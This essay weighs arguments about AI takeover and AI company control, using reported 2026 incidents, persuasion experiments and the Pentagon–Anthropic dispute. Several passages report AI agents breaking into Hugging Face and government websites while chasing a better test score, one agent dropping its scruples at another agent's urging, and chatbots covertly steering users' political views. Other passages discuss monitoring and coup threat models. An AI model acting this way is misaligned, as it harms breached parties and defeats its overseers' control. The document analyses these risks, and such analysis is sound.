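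The claim that AI does only what people want is therefore false. Mueller's more careful claim, that people can correct the mistakes, has been true so far, though corrections took between a few days and seven months. Those delays were tolerable because the mistakes did little damage while people were looking for them. His argument holds only if that remains true as companies give agents more important work.

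### Winning without understanding

The second inference depends on what "intelligent" means. If it means having real understanding or consciousness, an unintelligent machine can still be very good at getting results.

A chess program gives each position a score and searches for moves that lead to better ones. Searle did not dispute that such a program can beat any human player without knowing what a king is or that it is playing a game.

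A virus is a short set of genetic instructions in a protein shell, and it cannot perceive or plan anything. Copies that spread well become more common, and some of them kill the people they infect. The same process can, without any intent, produce strains that escape a vaccine.

The chess program and the virus show that strategy and killing can each occur without a mind, but neither shows that AI is dangerous. The chess program can outplay people, but only on a board. The virus acts in the world but cannot anticipate what doctors will do next, which is partly why people managed to eradicate smallpox. The worry about AI is that one system might combine strategic skill with the means to act. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a system's effects depend on what it can do, what people allow it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. Their list includes neither consciousness nor hostility.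 The agents at Hugging Face may well have understood nothing, as Searle would have argued, but the company would still have had to replace its passwords.

A more promising version of the inference is that something without understanding will fail at problems nobody has prepared it for. Unlike a claim about consciousness, this is a prediction people can check. It also resembles Mueller's doubts about whether computers can be creative.

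Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test, because a machine cannot have memorised an answer that nobody knows. One such problem was to find a shortcut for multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers that would also speed up work on larger tables. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications. The best shortcut of this kind for ordinary or complex numbers dated from 1969 and took 49. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found one that takes 48.

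AI has also made discoveries outside mathematics. OpenAI says that in the July 2026 break-in, its agents found and combined previously unknown security flaws. Such discoveries are hard to reconcile with Lovelace's remark that a machine cannot originate anything, unless "originate" requires a conscious mind, in which case the remark is irrelevant to what machines can achieve.

Mathematics does suit these systems unusually well, because a computer can check many of the answers. AlphaEvolve has language models propose programs and keeps building on those that score best in an automatic test. Most work can't be checked this way, and the systems involved in the July accidents sometimes reasoned very poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often took the maintainer for an AI agent because the project contained a file written for an AI coding assistant, though a human developer who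 used such an assistant could have had the same file. The agents at Hugging Face also interfered with one another, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

These weaknesses offer some protection, because running a country or taking one over involves many judgements that nobody can check automatically, and a system that reasons like this would probably make bad mistakes. The protection is much weaker where one narrow skill is enough to do serious harm. Hacking is one such skill, and hackers, like mathematicians, soon find out whether an attempt has worked. Later models may also reason better than those in the July accidents, which date from the middle of 2026.

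### The obedience dilemma

If powerful AI reliably did what its owners wanted, the argument about misaligned power-seeking would not apply, but the company-control argument still would. A company that hoped to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders would need obedient AI. Such AI would also be useful to a terrorist who obtained it.

If powerful AI often does something other than what its owners want, a company can't count on it to carry out a coup, which makes the company-control argument weaker. But the argument that people could lose control of AI requires systems that disobey in this way.

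This is a problem for anyone who rejects both arguments because AI is a tool. Obedience weakens one argument, but the other depends on it. Rejecting both therefore requires a further premise, either that AI will remain too weak to do existential harm whoever directs it, or that checks on AI and its owners will hold.

A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. Let p be the probability that powerful AI obeys its owners. Let a be the probability of an existential catastrophe if it does, and b the probability if it does not. The overall probability is then

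P = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If a were 4 per cent and b were 10 per cent (both figures are invented), P would lie between 4 and 10 per cent whatever the value of p. Someone who became completely certain that AI was obedient could lower P only to 4 per cent. To lower it further, they would have to show that obedient AI was less dangerous than they had thought.

The dilemma does not show that a or b is large. A company with an obedient AI workforce would still face the law and its rivals. Disobedience is usually just failure. A system that ignored its instructions at random would be useless, and its owners would stop using it. The loss-of-control argument requires competent disobedience that consistently pursues the same goal. The agents in the July accidents were competent, but their goal was a better test score.

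One objection is that calling an AI "obedient" doesn't specify whom it obeys. A company could train its systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's own chief executive, as Cotra recommends. Such a system would disobey its owner in those cases but remain under human control. This offers a way out of the dilemma, and the agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face are some evidence that it could work. But another agent with scruples abandoned them when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. And because the company does the training, outsiders would need a reliable way to confirm that it had trained the systems to refuse.

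Mixed cases are harder, because real systems obey some orders and not others. If a plot has 20 steps that each require the AI to obey an order, and it obeys 95 per cent of the time, the whole plot succeeds with a probability of 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. A single refusal might also alert the public. Such an AI could be too unreliable for a usurper and too compliant to seize power for itself. It might then be safer than either perfectly obedient or thoroughly disobedient AI. The dilemma is therefore not conclusive, because the overall probability could fall below both a and b.

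But the calculation assumes that each failure is independent. Human soldiers decide individually whether to fire on a crowd, whereas a thousand copies of one model will probably respond to the same order in much the same way. Nearly all of them might then obey the usurper, or almost none. Even if failures were independent, the plot would succeed about 82 per cent of the time at 99 per cent obedience.

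The timing of the disobedience also matters. Owners who have seen a system obey them in small matters may put it in charge of large ones. The system could then help them take power from everyone else before it stops following their orders, a risk that Davidson and his co-authors warned would-be plotters about. This partial obedience could be worse than complete obedience or complete disobedience, because the public would suffer a human takeover and then an AI takeover.

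Replays of AISI's incident suggest where partial obedience breaks down. The models usually answered direct questions well but behaved badly in the middle of a long, difficult task. Seizing a country would be a very long and difficult task, so these results should not reassure a would-be usurper or anyone else. An owner who judges a system by its answers will overestimate how well it obeys.

Most people who reject both dangers rely on a further premise. Newport expects AI to stay too weak to be dangerous, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect checks to hold. AlphaEvolve's discovery and the break-in at Hugging Face make it risky to assume AI will stay weak at intellectual work or hacking, though they are little evidence about its physical power. Sienicki and Sienicki compare AI's capabilities with people's combined ability to monitor, restrain and interrupt it. If capabilities grow faster, the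 gap widens, but they point out that this does not prove control has failed, since safeguards may start with plenty of margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. There is no agreed way to measure either AI's capabilities or people's ability to control it.

The two dangers also call for different checks. After the July incident, OpenAI isolated its agents more strictly, required monitoring of their reasoning and began training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. These are sensible protections against AI escaping its developer's control and should reduce b. They also make the AI more obedient to OpenAI, which does nothing to reduce a and could increase it. Reducing a requires checks by people the company does not control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two outside research organisations published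 their own accounts on the same day as OpenAI. These organisations could examine what the agents had done, but they had no power to stop a company whose leaders wanted to misuse the agents.

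## How far company algorithms change what people think and do

A company that could change what people believe would not need to hack or fight anyone. The company-control argument starts from the premise that AI systems increasingly make or filter the decisions that shape people's lives. Many of its supporters assume that whoever runs those systems can steer the people who use them, and Zuboff adds that companies have a commercial reason to try. Researchers have run large experiments to test whether companies can steer people this way, first on social media and more recently on chatbots.

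### Messages and feeds

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message at the top of their feeds encouraging them to vote. It had a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. Another 611,000 users got the message without the pictures, and 613,000 got no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records and found that the message with friends' pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the message without them made no difference.

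Close friends of people who saw the message were also more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes in all, including 280,000 from these friends. Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) estimated that the message raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points and added about 270,000 voters, though the rise was statistically significant only after they controlled for whether people had voted in 2010.

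Facebook chose at random who saw the messages, so the messages favoured neither party. A company that showed them only to likely supporters of one party could win that party votes without changing anyone's opinion, and people who weren't shown the messages would have little reason to notice.

Changing opinions through a feed has proved harder. Around the 2020 presidential election, Meta worked with academics to alter what consenting Facebook users saw. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 of them. For three months, Facebook showed fewer posts from sources that shared a user's politics, so these made up 36 per cent of what the user saw instead of 54 per cent. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. In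 a related experiment, summarised in IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change either.

Feed algorithms may matter more than these results suggest, because both experiments began with people who had already used the algorithm for years. If it had led them to follow new accounts, those accounts would still be in their feeds after it was switched off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the effects of switching an algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks.

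About 1,200 of these people had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also became 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party allegiance did not change. Among people who already had the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect.

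The algorithm had led new users to follow more conservative activists, which probably explains much of the difference. But people who choose a chronological feed may be easier or harder to influence in ways the researchers could not measure.

Earlier research that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, so these shifts may not be due to Elon Musk, who had recently bought the platform. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological one, so a formula that promotes popular posts might produce a political slant that nobody intended. The experiment shows that a company's algorithm can change people's opinions, but it doesn't show that the company chose which way they would change.

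*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether deliberately changing what people see in their feeds affects their feelings about the other party. The study, which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title, involved 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. For a week, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and moved them up or down the feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points when they saw fewer such posts and fell by 2.5 when they saw more. Those changes are roughly as large as the change in Americans' feelings over three years, though the margins of error were almost as large as the effects.

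About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. One of the researchers stressed to Northeastern Global News that they had removed nothing, so a user looking for censorship would not have found any. Ranking is therefore a convenient way to influence people secretly, even if a week of it has little effect.

### Chatbots that argue openly

Unlike a feed, which mostly rearranges what other people have written, a chatbot can reply to a person's own objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking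 to a person or an AI.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. It beat professional fundraising canvassers by 5.9 points. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

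The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when they slowed it down. The more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

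AI could also persuade people to give money, at least in small amounts. In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. A company that wanted lasting influence would probably have to keep repeating its arguments.

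*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a campaign relied on the same few models, the suppliers could favour one side by deciding which positions the models would argue for.

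### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes discussing a subject the researchers chose. A company that wanted to secretly steer its customers would have to do it while they asked about recipes, homework or their jobs.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came much closer to that situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Everyone else had the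 same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, some of these users had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support in an imagined ballot | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
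| 95% confidence interval for the ballot | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The 1-point change is small enough to be due to chance, but the hidden persuasion had a statistically significant effect on a more sensitive measure that combined three questions.

This experiment is the most direct evidence about secret steering because it made one undisclosed change to a chatbot's standing instructions while people went on using it for their own purposes, as a company could. Studies that pay people to debate a policy don't test whether a company could get the policy into the conversation at all. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it relates to everyday questions about work and money. Even so, the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then gave all users economic news and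 suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered it.

Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument did not change their minds more. A passing mention is probably a weak form of persuasion. A typical hidden attempt included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

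A hidden slant works better when people are already discussing the subject. During the practice weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told the chatbot to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the effect remained three weeks later. But people rarely bring up elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, although the midterms were weeks away.

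People who had the slanted chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that secret persuasion could alienate some of a company's customers. However, the differences were less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and the group trusted and used the chatbot about as much as everyone else. Relying on customers leaving as the main safeguard would therefore be a mistake.

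A determined company could also do more than the researchers, who gave the model a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train it to be more persuasive. But most people have firmer views about parties and candidates than about basic income, so the same method would probably have less effect in an election.

### What one percentage point could do in an election

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election between two candidates, A and B. Three million of them use the same chatbot, whose owner secretly prefers B, and the chatbot gets 1 in every 100 of its users to switch from A to B. This is a generous estimate of the chatbot's effect, because the experiment's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, whereas many of these users would already support B.

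The chatbot then moves 30,000 votes from A to B. Each switch changes the gap between them by two votes, so the total change is 60,000. If A would otherwise have won by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent, a lead of 40,000, B now wins by 20,000.

Real elections can be much closer. As Bond and colleagues recall, George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. If 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won the state and become president. At the same rate of 1 in 100, a chatbot would have needed only 26,900 users in Florida to change the result.

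This would be a serious abuse, but it would not amount to control. If A were ahead by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent, more than 250,000 people, or over 8 per cent of the chatbot's users, would have to switch for B to win. The owner would need the luck of a close race, and a rival company might be pushing the other way. B would have no obligation to the company, might not even know what it had done, and would have to face the voters again a few years later. Hadshar doubts that interfering with what people know would be enough by itself to concentrate power, and these numbers make that doubt look reasonable.

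### More people, more time and more systems

The experiments may still understate the combined influence of several companies. Each changed a single system for some of its users and left the rest of society as it was, so people with the slanted chatbot still had the same newspapers, friends and rival chatbots. The company-control argument is about a future in which a few companies supply most of people's information. If several systems leaned the same way, people would have fewer chances to hear the other side, and the combined effect might be much larger than these results suggest. The effects might mostly cancel out if the systems leaned in different directions, but none of these experiments tested either possibility.

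Multiplying a small effect by a billion users does not give a reliable estimate of the total, because people also influence one another. In Facebook's 2010 experiment, about four fifths of the extra votes came from close friends of those who saw the message. Velez and colleagues compared individuals from three large populations, so they could not have detected much of an opinion's spread from person to person. But an attempt to persuade a billion users would also give journalists and opponents many more chances to notice it and respond.

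The evidence on whether these effects last or grow is mixed. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks of hidden persuasion showed no clear sign that its effect was building up, and the effects of open persuasion faded over several months. However, X users who followed new accounts because of the algorithm tended to keep following them. Nobody knows what happens to people who rely on one company's chatbot from childhood, because such chatbots have not existed long enough.

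### How Musk's company changed Grok

Elon Musk has already publicly changed the political answers of Grok, the chatbot owned by his company xAI. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Grok then answered the same question with low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

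To find out how far such changes had gone, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok using the standing instructions that xAI had given it at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). FlowingData (2025) reported that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Musk could therefore change what Grok said quickly, but had much less control over the overall result.

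Some of the instructions were quite general. One was to assume that some information from the media was biased, and Fortune (2025) reported that users soon complained of a shift to the right in Grok's answers. Separately, users found that a new version, Grok 4, searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that xAI then appeared to remove this behaviour in an update.

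In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. Gizmodo called it a mystery who had made the change. Nothing published at the time showed that Musk ordered it, so the incident is weaker evidence about the owner's influence. It did show that someone with access to Grok's instructions could change what the chatbot told the public by editing a few lines of text.

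People found out about these changes because they were clumsy or because Musk announced them. xAI also published Grok's instructions after the May incident, which made later changes easier to trace. A more careful company could keep its instructions private and make smaller changes through training. Velez and colleagues argue that independent auditors could still detect mass persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions, since the slant has to appear in its answers. Many people must see a slant for it to persuade many people, so it should be easier to find than a secret loyalty, which can stay hidden until some rare situation arises.

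None of these reports measured whether Grok's users changed their opinions. The eight-week experiment is a reason not to assume that they did just because Grok's answers changed.

### Decisions that need no persuasion

A company can also steer people without persuading them. A voter can ignore a chatbot's advice, but people have to live with the result when software rejects their job application, refuses them a loan, raises a price or cuts their shifts.

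This power grows when many organisations use the same system. Suppose someone applies for ten jobs, and each employer independently has a 50 per cent chance of rejecting the application at the first stage. The chance that all ten reject it is about 0.1 per cent. If all ten use the same screening model with the same settings, and it gives the same result each time, the chance is 50 per cent.

In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by how much their treatment would probably cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of automatically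 selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Hospitals and insurers were using tools of this kind on roughly 200 million Americans a year.

This affected patients regardless of what they believed, and most probably never knew they had a score. Nobody seems to have intended the result. The researchers found the problem because they could compare the scores with patients' medical records, and the developer then worked with them on a version that greatly reduced the bias.

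This is much stronger evidence of company influence than a 1-point change in opinion, because one technical choice affected who got medical help across a country. But hospitals could still stop using the algorithm, and doctors could recommend patients it had missed. Automated decisions would support the strong form of the company-control argument only if people had no alternative. That could happen, for example, if the same few companies' systems decided who got work, credit and public services, and no customer, court or government could overrule them.

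## Whether a company or its AI could overpower a state

A court or a government can overrule a company only while it is stronger than the company. The company-control argument holds only if AI ends that advantage. The strongest AI certainly had few owners in late 2026, but it is much less clear how much their lead would help them against a state with an army.

### How concentrated the leading developers are

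Cotra counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top companies and regards ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, describes the wider field as a handful of laboratories in the United States and China. In the interview Angelo reports, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" that the leaders of a few companies had gained so much power "almost overnight, almost by accident".

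Models whose weights anyone can download are some months behind the leading models. They give smaller companies and governments a fallback, but running a large workforce of AI agents still takes many chips, and a few companies control most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on other companies for chips and data centres, so a government that could not match their models might still stop them by cutting off their hardware.

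States are also much richer than companies. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1 per cent. A company with just under 1 per cent would have to grow roughly 25-fold to match the largest economy. No company could overpower a large state with its present wealth alone, so the argument depends on AI giving a company a sudden advantage.

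### What a three-month lead is worth

Cotra gives no figures for how much more capable a lead of a few months would make an AI developer's systems if AI sped up research. The length of software tasks that an agent can complete is a convenient measure of capability, because research cited by the United Nations panel put its doubling time at four to seven months.

Suppose that this length doubles every D months at normal speed, that two companies follow the same path L months apart, and that AI then makes progress s times as fast. Once both companies have sped up, the leader's agents can complete tasks longer than the runner-up's by a factor of

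2<sup>sL/D</sup>.

For a lead of three months, this gives:

| Doubling time at normal speed | Gap at normal speed | Gap at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 181 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 20 times |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 6 times |

If the runner-up's agents could do a job that takes a person one working day, the leader's agents at normal speed could do one that takes about a day and a half. At ten times that speed, they could do a job that takes a person anywhere from a month to eight or nine months. In the fast case, the leader's agents would be a different kind of worker, which it could sell or keep for itself.

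The gap opens during the three months when the leader has sped up and the runner-up has not. After that, both progress at the same rate and the ratio between them stays constant. To prevent the gap, a government would have to notice the acceleration and respond within those three months, which is less time than most legislatures take to pass a law.

A shorter burst would matter much less. If the leader progressed ten times as fast for only one month, perhaps because it then ran short of chips for experiments, the gap would peak at about 3 times with a doubling time of seven months, or 8 times with a doubling time of four months. It would shrink again when the runner-up had its own fast month.

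The calculation assumes that nobody steals the leader's model or copies its methods, and that the runner-up stays equally far behind. Tenfold is a round number rather than a forecast. A system that can do jobs 20 times as long also doesn't have 20 times the military power. An agent that can complete an eight-month software project might be extremely effective at hacking but useless for physical tasks such as loading a missile.

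### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States government and Anthropic clashed openly over a contract in 2026. The dispute is the most direct evidence so far of what happens when a leading AI company refuses a state's demands.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

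The government did much more than cancel the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth took three further actions on 27 February and 3 March. They designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

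Officials feared, among other things, that a supplier could gain leverage over an army. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael thought the episode left it in doubt whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

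Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and struck down one designation in August. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she found the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

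The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology" during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

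The majority held that a company could be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch did not reassure them, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using an old version forever. Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government disliked. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

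On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation was still in force when Morse wrote on 20 November.

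The government has had the upper hand in this dispute so far, and where it lost, a judge ruled against it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The company resisted only by refusing a contract term and going to court. One of the three leading developers could not keep two restrictions in a contract, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies already rule their governments.

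However, the Pentagon could take a hard line because it expected to find a substitute. Its order gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If Claude had been 20 times as capable as any competitor, or had been running the army's logistics, the Pentagon might not have considered giving it up. The dispute shows that the state is stronger while several suppliers have roughly equal capabilities, and Cotra expects an intelligence explosion to end that parity.

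This also offers little reassurance to someone who fears that a few people will rule through AI. The government was trying to remove the company's restrictions on some military and surveillance uses. A state strong enough to discipline AI companies could also force them to supply the loyal systems an official would need for a coup.

### The White House commitment

Four days after the appeals court's ruling, some 20 AI executives and investors had lunch at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) lists Amodei among them, along with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Trump and the executives of the largest companies signed a commitment described as "morally binding".

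The document encourages companies to put internal controls on the training of models, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who would report to an independent committee. Zuckerberg said this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement, but did not say what they would be.

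Görgen, a severe critic of the arrangement, regards it as self-regulation with the president's endorsement. That seems a fair description of the enforcement. A report to the board might well stop an engineer, or an executive acting alone, but it would do little to stop a plan the board supported or a founder who controlled the board. The agreement also seems designed to deal with escaping agents, so it is unlikely to do much to prevent a takeover by their owners.

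Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues, so the companies remain subject to ordinary law. But enforcement depends on someone discovering what the companies' systems have done. In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI did not notice, and an independent laboratory, Transluce, discovered the intrusions. Görgen also reports that OpenAI learned in August that another agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

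The government that threatened Anthropic's business over two contract terms did not ask for public inspection of how any company trains its models. The state has real power over the companies, but officials decide when to use it. They used it when a company refused a request, and a company preparing to take power would presumably be careful to grant every request.

### The East India Company

One company, the English East India Company, has already overpowered states. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. In 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 of its troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal, whose army was many times larger. Clive had secretly arranged for one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, to hold back his men, and the company then put Mir Jafar on the throne. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect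 Bengal's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it governed much of India with an army of around 200,000, about twice the size of Britain's own.

The East India Company never overpowered Britain. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law in 1773 to regulate it. In 1784 the government set up a board to supervise its political decisions. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. After much of its Indian army rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred its territories and troops to the Crown.

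This history supports the view that a home government usually wins in the end. The company owed its monopoly to a charter that Parliament had to renew, and it needed British money and the British navy. AI companies depend on their governments in some of the same ways. Their data centres are also easier to reach than Bengal was, since a letter to Calcutta could take six months, while an American official can drive to most of the data centres.

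But Britain was slow to act. Parliament passed its first serious regulation 16 years after Plassey and took another 85 to remove the company from power. Shareholders sat in Parliament, and employees who had made fortunes in India returned to buy seats. If AI companies could turn a lead into military strength within months or a few years, a state that acted as slowly as Parliament did would respond far too late.

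The way the company lost India also makes the example less reassuring. Parliament acted when it did because the company's own soldiers had stopped obeying. An army of AI systems that reliably followed orders would have removed that danger, as the argument about dispensable human cooperation predicts. The people of Bengal also gained no say over their government when the Crown took over from the company, and Britain ruled India for another 89 years.

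### Why a head of government may be the likelier ruler

Forethought, the research group that published Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report on coups, released estimates on 26 November 2026 that fit this history quite well. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

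Heads of government account for most of that 23 per cent. In the two likeliest scenarios, an autocratic state gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes involving an AI company leader add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

That reason applies to a company acting against its government but not to one in partnership with the president, so the 8 per cent is a poor guide to how often a company would be involved. The company could supply the AI and the president the legal authority, and each would remove an obstacle that the other would have faced alone. The public might have trouble telling which of them was in charge.

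The estimates are largely personal judgements with wide ranges. They combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. They also depend on two assumptions. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that both would hold would cut the 23 per cent to about 12, and the 8 per cent to 4, before adding anything for futures in which one or both fail. The estimates suggest that supporters of the company-control argument may be wrong to see companies as the main threat, but even 4 per cent is a high probability for permanent rule by a company's leaders.

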